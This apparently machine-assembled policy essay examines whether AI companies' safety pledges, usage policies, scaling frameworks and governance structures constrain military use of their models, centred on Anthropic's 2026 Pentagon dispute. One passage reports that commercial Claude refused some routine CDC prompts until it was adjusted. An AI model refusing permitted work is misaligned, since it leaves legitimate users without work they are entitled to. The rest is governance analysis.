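# Whether AI Company Safety Pledges Can Constrain Military and National-Security Use of Frontier Models

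## What AI companies promise and how armed forces obtain their models

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often publicly promise to limit how customers may use their products. Since 2024, several have also supplied the US armed forces and intelligence agencies, and these sales can conflict with their promises. This happened openly in early 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of national-security systems. The dispute left an unusually full record of what happens to a company's promise when the customer is a government.

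A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write, analyze documents, program computers and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. There is no agreed test for which models qualify. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) used "frontier" to describe the companies that lead development of the most advanced models, and in July 2025 it made awards to four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Any such list dates quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the leader changed every month and maybe every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

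A frontier model's generality probably matters more than its capability when a developer tries to limit its use. A missile maker knows roughly what the buyer will do with the missile, but a model that shortens procurement documents can also sort intercepted messages. The model's developer therefore has to rely on rules, or on safeguards that detect prohibited uses as they happen.

### Four kinds of commitment

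People use "safety commitment" for several different things, and the differences lie mostly in who owes what to whom.

A pledge is a company's public promise, not required by law, about how it will build, sell or restrict its models. The company owes the promise to the public, and no customer signs it. A red line is a use that a company says it will not permit for any customer. Anthropic's chief executive drew two on February 26, 2026, when he wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had never been part of the company's Pentagon contracts and should not be added now.

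A usage policy places obligations on the customer rather than the company. It is the company's list of rules on what customers may do with a model, and it binds a customer only if a contract makes it do so. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is that contract for individual subscribers, and it includes the policy. A customer who breaks the rules risks losing access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider, an authorized reseller or another firm's product. It prohibits weapons design, targeting, battlefield management and tracking people without their consent.

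Armed forces could do little of their core work under those rules, so Anthropic reserves the right to negotiate different ones with governments. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers before doing so, including the agency's legal authorities, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it is under. The resulting rules can be far looser than the public ones. By January 2026, the firms supplying Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a version that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy on Anthropic's website therefore does not show what a military customer may do with Claude.

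A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing and limiting dangerous model capabilities. The company commits to run certain tests, and to add protections or hold a model back if the results are bad enough. Customers may never notice the framework, but it can determine what a government gets. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous they could be. When Anthropic first loosened its rules for selected agencies, in June 2024, it limited the exceptions to models at level 2, according to its *Expanding access to Claude for government*.

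The last kind is a contract term, which binds both signatories and which a court can in principle enforce. A term may support a company's limits by barring the government from using a model for a certain purpose, or weaken them by requiring the company to allow any lawful use. The Pentagon demanded an any-lawful-use clause from Anthropic in fall 2025, and a January 2026 memorandum extended the demand to all of the department's contracts for AI services.

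The same limit can take several of these forms at once. Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance became a pledge when Amodei published it. It was also a rule in the usage policy for Pentagon work, and so a contractual duty for the firms that accepted that policy. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, argues that companies began writing such rules because governments had no clear framework of their own, and that contracts are a poor substitute for one.

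### How a model reaches an armed force

A military customer can buy a model from its developer, rent it from a cloud provider, receive it inside another contractor's software, or download it. Anthropic supplied its models in the first three ways between June 2024 and July 2025, starting with cloud rental.

Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft run models on their own computers and sell access. In June 2024 Anthropic put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet into Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and its separate cloud region for government work. Agencies get computers that already meet government security standards, and the developer doesn't have to build any. But the agency now gets the model through a second company, which has its own terms. Gizmodo's *Pentagon reportedly used Microsoft workaround to test OpenAI models despite ban* relays a Wired report, based on unnamed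 sources, that the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, when OpenAI still prohibited military use. Microsoft confirmed that it had opened the service to the US government that year and that Microsoft's own terms applied.

An integrator is a contractor that builds another company's model into a system for a government customer. The main one here is Palantir, a data-analysis firm with large defense contracts. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude would run inside Palantir's AI Platform on Amazon's cloud. The environment was accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's tier for cloud systems that hold information classified up to secret. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) describes a similar arrangement from August of that year, in which Microsoft and Palantir offered services built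 on GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings. Fortune adds that such partnerships can hide OpenAI's role because the contract records list the partner as the main contractor. According to Rosen, Palantir is also the main channel through which Claude reaches the British Ministry of Defence.

Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon came in July 2025. Anthropic described it as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement" under which the Pentagon could spend up to $200 million. Calibre Defence's *Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* explains that such an agreement is legally binding but frees both sides from many of the regulations that govern ordinary defense contracts. Anthropic was to work with Pentagon staff on prototypes adapted to the department's data. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same limit.

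The Pentagon kept its indirect routes to models after the direct agreement. It had been using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national-security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. In the statement announcing the four awards, CDAO said staff could also use commercial models through an Army workspace run on Ask Sage's software and within the Pentagon's data systems. One of those systems is Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies and commanders use for planning and targeting. One headquarters can therefore get the same model through several routes, under different agreements.

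The simplest way for armed forces to obtain a model is to download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some developers publish these, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models and had offered the models to defense partners by November 2024, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*. A license can attach conditions to the download, but the developer has no account to suspend and learns nothing about how the model is used afterward.

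Who has promised what depends on how the government obtains the model. In a direct sale, the government itself can accept a limit. When the model comes through an integrator, the developer's agreement is with the integrator, and the limit applies to soldiers and analysts only if the integrator's own contract with the government repeats it. A developer further removed from the users also knows less about how they use its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce its policy there, which left the limit "purely contractual".

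### The two contested uses

Most military uses of language models are undisputed. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the work that Anthropic supports. Each of the company's two exceptions is closely related to a use that it accepts.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Suppose a model analyzes drone footage, reports a column of trucks and suggests three ways to block the road, and an officer reviews them and orders one. This is operational planning with a human decision, which the companies accept. If the model instead selected a truck from the footage and launched the strike without human approval, it would be running a fully autonomous weapon.

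Many real systems fall between those two cases. Rosen points to software that generates targets or advises commanders, already in use in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, which contributes to lethal force without qualifying as lethal autonomy. An officer who spends only a few seconds approving each target on a machine-generated list still formally makes the decision. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Rosen notes that the directive is internal policy rather than a statute, so the department could revise it without a vote in Congress.

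Amodei describes mass domestic surveillance as using AI to automatically assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of any person's life, for very large numbers of people. Foreign intelligence is a related use that is accepted. An analyst may ask Claude to search reports on a foreign army for signs of an attack; Anthropic's 2024 exceptions allowed several purposes, including warning of military activity. By contrast, an agency would be conducting mass domestic surveillance if it bought the location and browsing records of millions of Americans and had Claude compile a file on each of them.

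Amodei says that US agencies can already buy such records legally without a warrant. A lawful-use clause therefore lets agencies buy and analyze the records, while the promise forbids the analysis. The promise also covers only domestic surveillance. Neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, as Rosen observes, so this limit does not protect a British or German reader.

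The Pentagon's side disputes that these categories are usable. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* quotes a senior administration official as saying that they contained a considerable gray area, and that the department could not work by negotiating individual cases with a supplier. The objection has some force for weapons, because some systems fall in between. It is weaker for cases that are easy to classify, such as the file on every American.

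### What it would mean to constrain a state

Whether a pledge can constrain the Pentagon depends on what "constrain" means. The word has at least four senses, and a pledge may constrain the Pentagon in only one of them.

In the strongest sense, a pledge *prevents* a use, meaning that the state wanted to do something with AI and could not. For example, in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency. The refusals therefore prevented some uses, but only briefly and by accident. A pledge can also prevent a use on one company's model without preventing it on others. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February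 2026 that he had many other vendors to choose from. If one of them performs the task, the pledge has only kept Claude from being used for it.

A pledge *delays* a use when the state must first find or adapt a substitute. The official who spoke to Axios conceded that the Pentagon would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival models were behind in specialized government applications. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27, 2026. Vincent reported in mid-September that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other suppliers, with the rest due by the end of the month. The whole migration would therefore take about seven months, although the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". These dates track the change of supplier but do not show that the Pentagon had planned either contested use and had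 to postpone it.

A pledge *raises the cost* of a use when the state can still go ahead but must spend more money or staff time, or accept worse tools. It is unclear how much the transition from Claude burdened the Pentagon in these ways. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the transition had "been great", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He was in charge of the migration, so he had a strong reason to describe it favorably. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but blamed the restrictions on those systems rather than the choice of model. This category covers only burdens on the state. It excludes harm the government does to the company's business in response to a pledge, though such harm may well discourage future pledges.

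Finally, a pledge can *expose* a use, or the demand for it, to public and legal scrutiny. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails about draft contract language. Such talks normally stay private, but these emails entered a court record because Anthropic refused and then sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted from them in the August order that ruled largely for the company. Legislators, judges and voters can act on what is exposed, but there is no guarantee that they will. The court also acknowledged in that order that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and in September a federal appeals court denied Anthropic's challenge to a separate designation, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

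Whether a promise constrains a government customer in any of these senses depends on several conditions, and it makes sense to check them in the order they arise. The first questions are what the promise says, including any changes the company has made to it, and whether anyone can hold the company to it. Someone must then write the promise into the government contract, build it into the model and its deployment, and be able to notice a breach. Even then, the government may use its powers as a state to punish the company for refusing, or it may buy from a competitor. The remaining option is legislation, which could set the limit without relying on a company's promise.

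## Reading a pledge and tracking its changes

A pledge can constrain an armed force only if it covers something the armed force might want to do. Some of the best-known AI commitments don't, and companies have since rewritten several of those that did. To judge a pledge, a reader needs to know which uses it names, which customers it exempts, which verbs create a duty, and who can amend it and with how much notice.

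In June 2018, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Both phrases are open to interpretation. A general-purpose model has no single principal purpose, so a model that ranks targets for an officer might fall outside the weapons clause, depending on whether "implementation" means the model or the whole system around it. Google also didn't name a treaty or body that decides which surveillance norms count. Kelleher (2018) noted the vagueness on the day of publication in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's usage policy was much more direct until January 10, 2024. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military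 and Warfare"* (2024), it banned "military and warfare" uses, which, read literally, included even an army clerk's paperwork.

Exemptions often appear apart from the prohibition. Google added below its list that it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, recruitment, search and rescue and other matters, so it never refused the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic keeps its government exceptions on a separate page from its usage policy. Meta's use policy for its Llama models barred military and warfare uses, but Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US national-security agencies and their contractors could have the models.

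A useful test of a pledge's verbs is whether an outsider could name an act that would break the pledge. Google's "will not design or deploy" passes, because selling a targeting system would have broken it. In the same principles, Google also promised to "work to limit" harmful applications, which requires only some effort. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains both kinds of wording. Anthropic "will maintain or improve" its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it only "expects" to meet a stricter standard, and it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

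Companies mostly reserve the power to amend their pledges. Google warns in a later edition of its *AI Principles* that the list of excluded applications "may evolve". OpenAI says in its current *Usage Policies* that it updates the rules as it learns, and offers a form for people who want to be notified of updates. Anthropic has a more formal procedure for changing its scaling policy. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance warning.

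Comparing archived copies of a pledge is the only reliable way to find what a company removed, because announcements and changelogs can omit it. In OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), the changelog entry for January 10, 2024 mentions clearer wording and more service-specific guidance, but not the removal of the military ban. When Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue in February 2025, its blog post didn't mention the removal, as Senator Markey's office (2025) complained in a letter to the company. Tiku and De Vynck, in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, established the change from an Internet Archive copy, which showed the list still in place the previous Thursday.

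### The White House and Seoul commitments

Two sets of commitments have government backing and many signatories, so readers might expect them to cover military use. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and the White House (2023) announced eight more signatories that September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments. Companies promised to test models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on new models, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

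The commitments mention national security several times, always as something to protect from dangerous models or thieves. None of the eight mentions a military customer. The sixth comes closest to limiting use, since companies promised to report their models' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". A company could list autonomous weapons as an inappropriate use and still sell a model for them, because the commitment only requires it to publish the list. The commitments on particular models apply only to models more powerful than any released by mid-2023. The companies said they intended all eight to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

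In May 2024, sixteen organizations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI, signed a stronger text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it at all. This is a real and strongly worded duty, but it is easy to amend. The signatories' approaches "may evolve", and a company that changes its approach must give the public an update with its reasons.

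The Seoul text doesn't mention military use either. Signatories must consider the context in which customers will use a model, so a company could in theory decide that some military deployment crosses one of its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and is expected to seek input from its home government "as appropriate". For an American company, that is the government whose conduct the threshold would limit. A company could therefore keep every promise in both documents and still sell a model for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

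*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) provides some evidence on whether companies keep such promises. It scored the companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The study attributes part of the uncertainty to the commitments themselves, which are often vague and came with no mechanism for monitoring the companies or reporting to the public on what they had done. A low score may therefore mean that a company did little, or that it did the work but published nothing. The commitments also contain no military limit, so OpenAI's score is not evidence of how it would treat the Pentagon.

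The scores date from August 2025, and part of what they measured has since become a legal requirement. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted such a framework.

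### The record of revisions

Only the companies' own commitments addressed military use, and four companies have changed theirs since 2018. The table also includes Anthropic's safety framework because the company revised it in February 2026, at the same time as the Pentagon dispute.

| Date and company | Old text | New text | Stated reason | Nearby defense business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, Google | No published list of excluded AI uses | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | A leader in AI has a responsibility to get its use right | Google had just decided not to renew a Pentagon contract, Project Maven |
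| January 2024, OpenAI | Ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare", as The Intercept quoted it | Ban on harming people, with weapons as an example | Clarity, and room for suitable national-security work | Cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| June 2024, Anthropic | One usage policy for all customers | Negotiated exceptions for selected government agencies | Wider government access to Claude | Claude joined Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies |
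| November 2024, Meta | No military use of Llama | Llama open to US national-security agencies and contractors, as Clegg announced | US leadership in AI and global security | Contractors adapted Llama for defense work |
| February 2025, Google | The 2018 list | No list; Google weighs benefits against risks and follows "widely accepted principles" of international law | AI's spread, and global competition for leadership | Rivals had signed defense partnerships; Google won a Pentagon award in July |
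| February 2026, Anthropic | Pause training or deployment if safeguards fall short | Delay only in certain scenarios that depend on competitors | One company's pause may not make the world safer | Pentagon ultimatum on the same day |
| November 2026, OpenAI | Human review of high-stakes decisions in national security, as in OpenAI's 2025 text | Approval requirements for national-security and law-enforcement uses | Bringing existing national-security principles into the policy | OpenAI had signed a Pentagon agreement earlier in the year |

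Most of these changes gave governments more freedom, but the latest may give them less. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the approval requirements come from national-security principles that the company already had. Adding them to the public policy may therefore have changed little in practice.

### Why the texts changed

A company may weaken a pledge because a government threatens it, because it wants government contracts, because its rivals have already weakened theirs, or because its leaders have changed their minds. Each cause calls for different evidence. If the government coerced the company, a threat or demand must have come before the change, and the new text should give the government some of what it asked for. If the company wanted contracts, the old text should have hindered a sale. If it was following rivals, they must have made the same change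 first. A change of view is the hardest to confirm, because a company with any of the other motives can claim one.

Google made its pledge under pressure from its own staff. Project Maven used Google's technology to analyze video from military drones. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, Kelleher reports. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published the principles days later, according to AP. The Pentagon continued the project without Google. By 2024 Maven had located targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen for dozens of US airstrikes, according to an official cited by The Washington Times (2025). Google's withdrawal had changed the project's supplier, and the pledge then protected the company's settlement with its employees. The pledge would probably last only as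 long as those employees had leverage over the company.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI work, and senior vice president James Manyika explained why in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition, with companies and governments working together to support national security. A year later Google (2026) described the revision more blandly, as reflecting its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

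A change of view is possible, and Hassabis's position had certainly shifted. Tiku and De Vynck recall a 2015 interview in which he said that the terms of Google's purchase of his company, DeepMind, ruled out military and surveillance uses of its technology. But people had been making the argument about China since well before 2025, so it doesn't explain why Google acted then. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee whom they interviewed, pointed out that former chief executive Eric Schmidt had warned for years that China might overtake the United States.

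Rivalry explains the timing better. In late 2024, OpenAI had agreed to develop technology for the Pentagon with Anduril, a weapons maker, and Anthropic had joined with Palantir, which left Google an outlier among leading developers. Contracts probably mattered too, since Google won its Pentagon award five months later. Still, the old principles had not kept Google out of defense work. Tiku and De Vynck cite internal documents showing that Google gave Israel's Defense Ministry and armed forces greater access to its AI tools after October 7, 2023, while the pledge was in force. There is no public record of a US government threat. But Google donated $1 million to President Trump's inauguration and, like other technology companies, moved closer to the administration's positions, so it may have wanted to please the government without being threatened. There isn't enough evidence to separate that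 motive from rivalry or interest in contracts.

OpenAI's case is easier because the company named the work it wanted. It first told The Intercept that it had rewritten its policy to make it clearer and more universal. Spokesperson Niko Felix later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security uses, citing cybersecurity tools planned with DARPA. In a fuller statement quoted by Army Technology, OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA to secure open-source software and that the word "military" had made it unclear whether the policy allowed such work. These statements are good evidence that OpenAI changed the policy partly because it wanted government work, and there is no sign that it was coerced.

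But OpenAI removed more than that explanation required. It could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity, much as Anthropic wrote exceptions for selected agencies five months later. Felix would not say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology who reviewed the texts for The Intercept, thought the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, saw a shift from safety toward legal compliance, and noted that much military activity is lawful. The Pentagon later based its demand for any lawful use on the same distinction.

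Anthropic in 2024 and Meta a few months later changed their policies in order to work with governments, so these changes are easier to interpret. Anthropic's exceptions also opened a new market. The company could have written the same text because it believed democratic governments should have good AI or because it wanted to sell it to them, and nothing in the record distinguishes the two motives.

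Anyone could download Llama, so direct sales of the model were probably a weaker motive for Meta. Clegg argued that open American models would help the United States lead in AI and strengthen global security. Meyer (2024) linked the change to Meta's fight over open-source AI. US export rules can restrict open-source encryption software unless its makers publish it without limits on further sharing, and Meyer reasoned that Meta would not want similar rules for AI models. If Meyer is right, opening Llama to the armed forces was a way to show the US government that open models served its interests.

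Meta's partners had a more direct commercial interest. Scale AI, a data company, adapted Llama 3 into "Defense Llama", which can help plan military operations and analyze an adversary's weaknesses, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received similar access to Llama. By the time Meta published *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), it was also developing wearable equipment for US soldiers with Anduril. That later work is consistent with a commercial motive, but it doesn't show that Meta had the equipment in mind when it opened Llama.

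### Anthropic's revision of February 24, 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy and the Pentagon's demand that the company loosen its safeguards concerned different documents, so it is a mistake to read the revision as a concession to the Pentagon. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy on the same day that Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to loosen the safeguards or risk losing the company's Pentagon contract. News reports also used the word "safeguards" for both matters, and Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* covered both.

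Anthropic's scaling policy governs its own training and release of models. PC Gamer quotes the original 2023 wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures could not keep up. The word "implicitly" weakened the company's most famous promise, and Williams and Freund found that the first version also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". A later version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Many readers nevertheless took the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

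Version 3.0 reversed this arrangement. Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, but it now starts from more modest ones and promises more only in certain circumstances. It will delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic had previously made a future commitment to security strong enough to stop state-backed groups from stealing a model's weights, which became a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not lower any protection already in place.

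Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the dangerous thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Washington had turned against regulation. And a single company could not meet the requirements for the most capable future models. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

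None of these explanations mentions the Pentagon. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the revision was unrelated to the negotiations, as Gizmodo notes, and an unnamed source told Duffy and Eadicicco the same. These denials come from an interested party, so what the Pentagon had asked for is better evidence. Nine days before the revision, Anthropic told Axios that the talks concerned its usage policy, specifically its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dropping the pause commitment did not allow the Pentagon to do anything new with Claude. At most, it made a pause a little less likely to delay the next model. Two days after the revision, Amodei publicly refused to give up either limit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had just given in.

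The timing also makes it less likely that the ultimatum caused the policy change. Anthropic released the new policy with a safety roadmap and a first risk report, and it could hardly have prepared all three in a day. This doesn't rule out earlier pressure, since the Pentagon's demands dated back to the previous fall. Anthropic cited the political climate as one reason for the change, so the administration's hostility to regulation may have contributed indirectly to both the ultimatum and the new policy. However, this is a much weaker claim than that the Pentagon forced the change.

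The evidence suggests that both rivalry and a change of view led to the revision, but the two can't be separated because Anthropic argues that it must keep up with competitors in order to do safety research and influence the industry. A company that only wanted to keep selling better models would have good reason to make the same argument. Williams and Freund accept that the underlying problem is real. They add that another reason for the revision was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments because of the revision.

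Anthropic's usage exceptions had already mattered far more to a government customer than the pause, and a comparison of scaling policies would not show them. Anthropic now lists three later versions of its scaling policy (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), which took effect between April 2 and May 26, 2026.

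## Holding the company to its own pledge

A pledge binds a company only if someone other than the people who made it can enforce it. Before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, some employees regarded it as binding. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that staff told a longtime critic more than a dozen times that the scaling policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them. The comparison fails because Anthropic could rewrite its policy, while Ulysses couldn't untie himself.

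### What the directors owe

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its public offering, lists what they must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

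Very few of the people affected can enforce this duty. Under Delaware's corporation statute, directors owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the public purpose. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would have met the $2 million threshold. An American whose location records an agency had fed to Claude could not sue on this ground without owning enough stock, alone or together with other stockholders.

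The standard is also lenient. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't decide something that no person of sound judgment would approve. If Anthropic's board dropped the ban on fully autonomous weapons, it could argue that democracies need the best AI to deter attacks, and that this benefits humanity. If it kept the ban and lost a large contract, it could argue that unreliable weapons kill the wrong people. A court would probably accept either argument. The corporate form therefore protects the board from investors who want more revenue if it keeps the ban, but also protects the board if it drops the ban. Stockholders appear never to have used the duty to challenge a military contract in court.

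### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic wanted a legal structure that could commit it to safety while still letting it earn profits for investors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Its main addition to the public benefit corporation was a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a single special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

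Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the five trustee seats are filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization, and Ben Bernanke once led the Federal Reserve. Richard Fontaine heads a national-security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group that advises the government on national security. The trustees' backgrounds don't show how they would vote on Anthropic's red lines, but it would be a mistake to assume that the trust exists to keep Claude away from the armed forces.

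The trust can't veto a contract. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If executives agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected, and the new majority could then replace the chief executive. This power is real, but using it would be a slow and drastic response to a change in one contract clause. The trustees would also have to learn of the clause, which might be classified.

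The trust also has not always had its majority in practice. It fills four of the board's seven seats, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in early October that one of those four had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. Loops adds that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Giving the Pentagon a copy of a model's weights might trigger this requirement, but loosening the rules for a model the Pentagon already uses probably would not.

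Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds one share of Class F stock. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shares, the kind the public can buy. The founders lose this voting power once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, a traditional defense against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report.

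This strongly protects a refusal from shareholder pressure. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that public holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, which sell to the Pentagon themselves, hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. They would have to apply any pressure through their other dealings with Anthropic, such as supplying computing power.

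Shareholders may have little reason to object anyway. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15 percent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives for the third quarter of 2026. The government's reaction threatens far more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or not buy at all.

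However, Anthropic refused the Pentagon eight months before it filed this plan. In June, Fortune (2026) described an earlier arrangement under which a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. There is no public sign that investors tried to do so or to reverse the refusal. The founders' share may matter in a future dispute, but it can't explain the February one.

The pledge has much less protection from the founders. Dario Amodei, who announced the two red lines, is the chief executive and one of the seven founders. The trust is the only body in the company's structure that could stop him over the founders' objections, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees will receive a class of stock that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz also considers the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body.

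The one relevant test isn't encouraging. Anthropic's procedure for changing its scaling policy includes consulting the trust, yet Anthropic still dropped its pause commitment, though the trustees may well have agreed with the change. Anthropic could make its red lines harder to drop by writing them into its certificate of incorporation, which only the board and stockholders can amend. The founders could win the stockholder vote, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose the amendment. The certificate's public purpose currently mentions neither weapons nor surveillance.

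### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation with a mission-minded body above it, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on conditions. Under those conditions, directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns, on safety and security questions, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.

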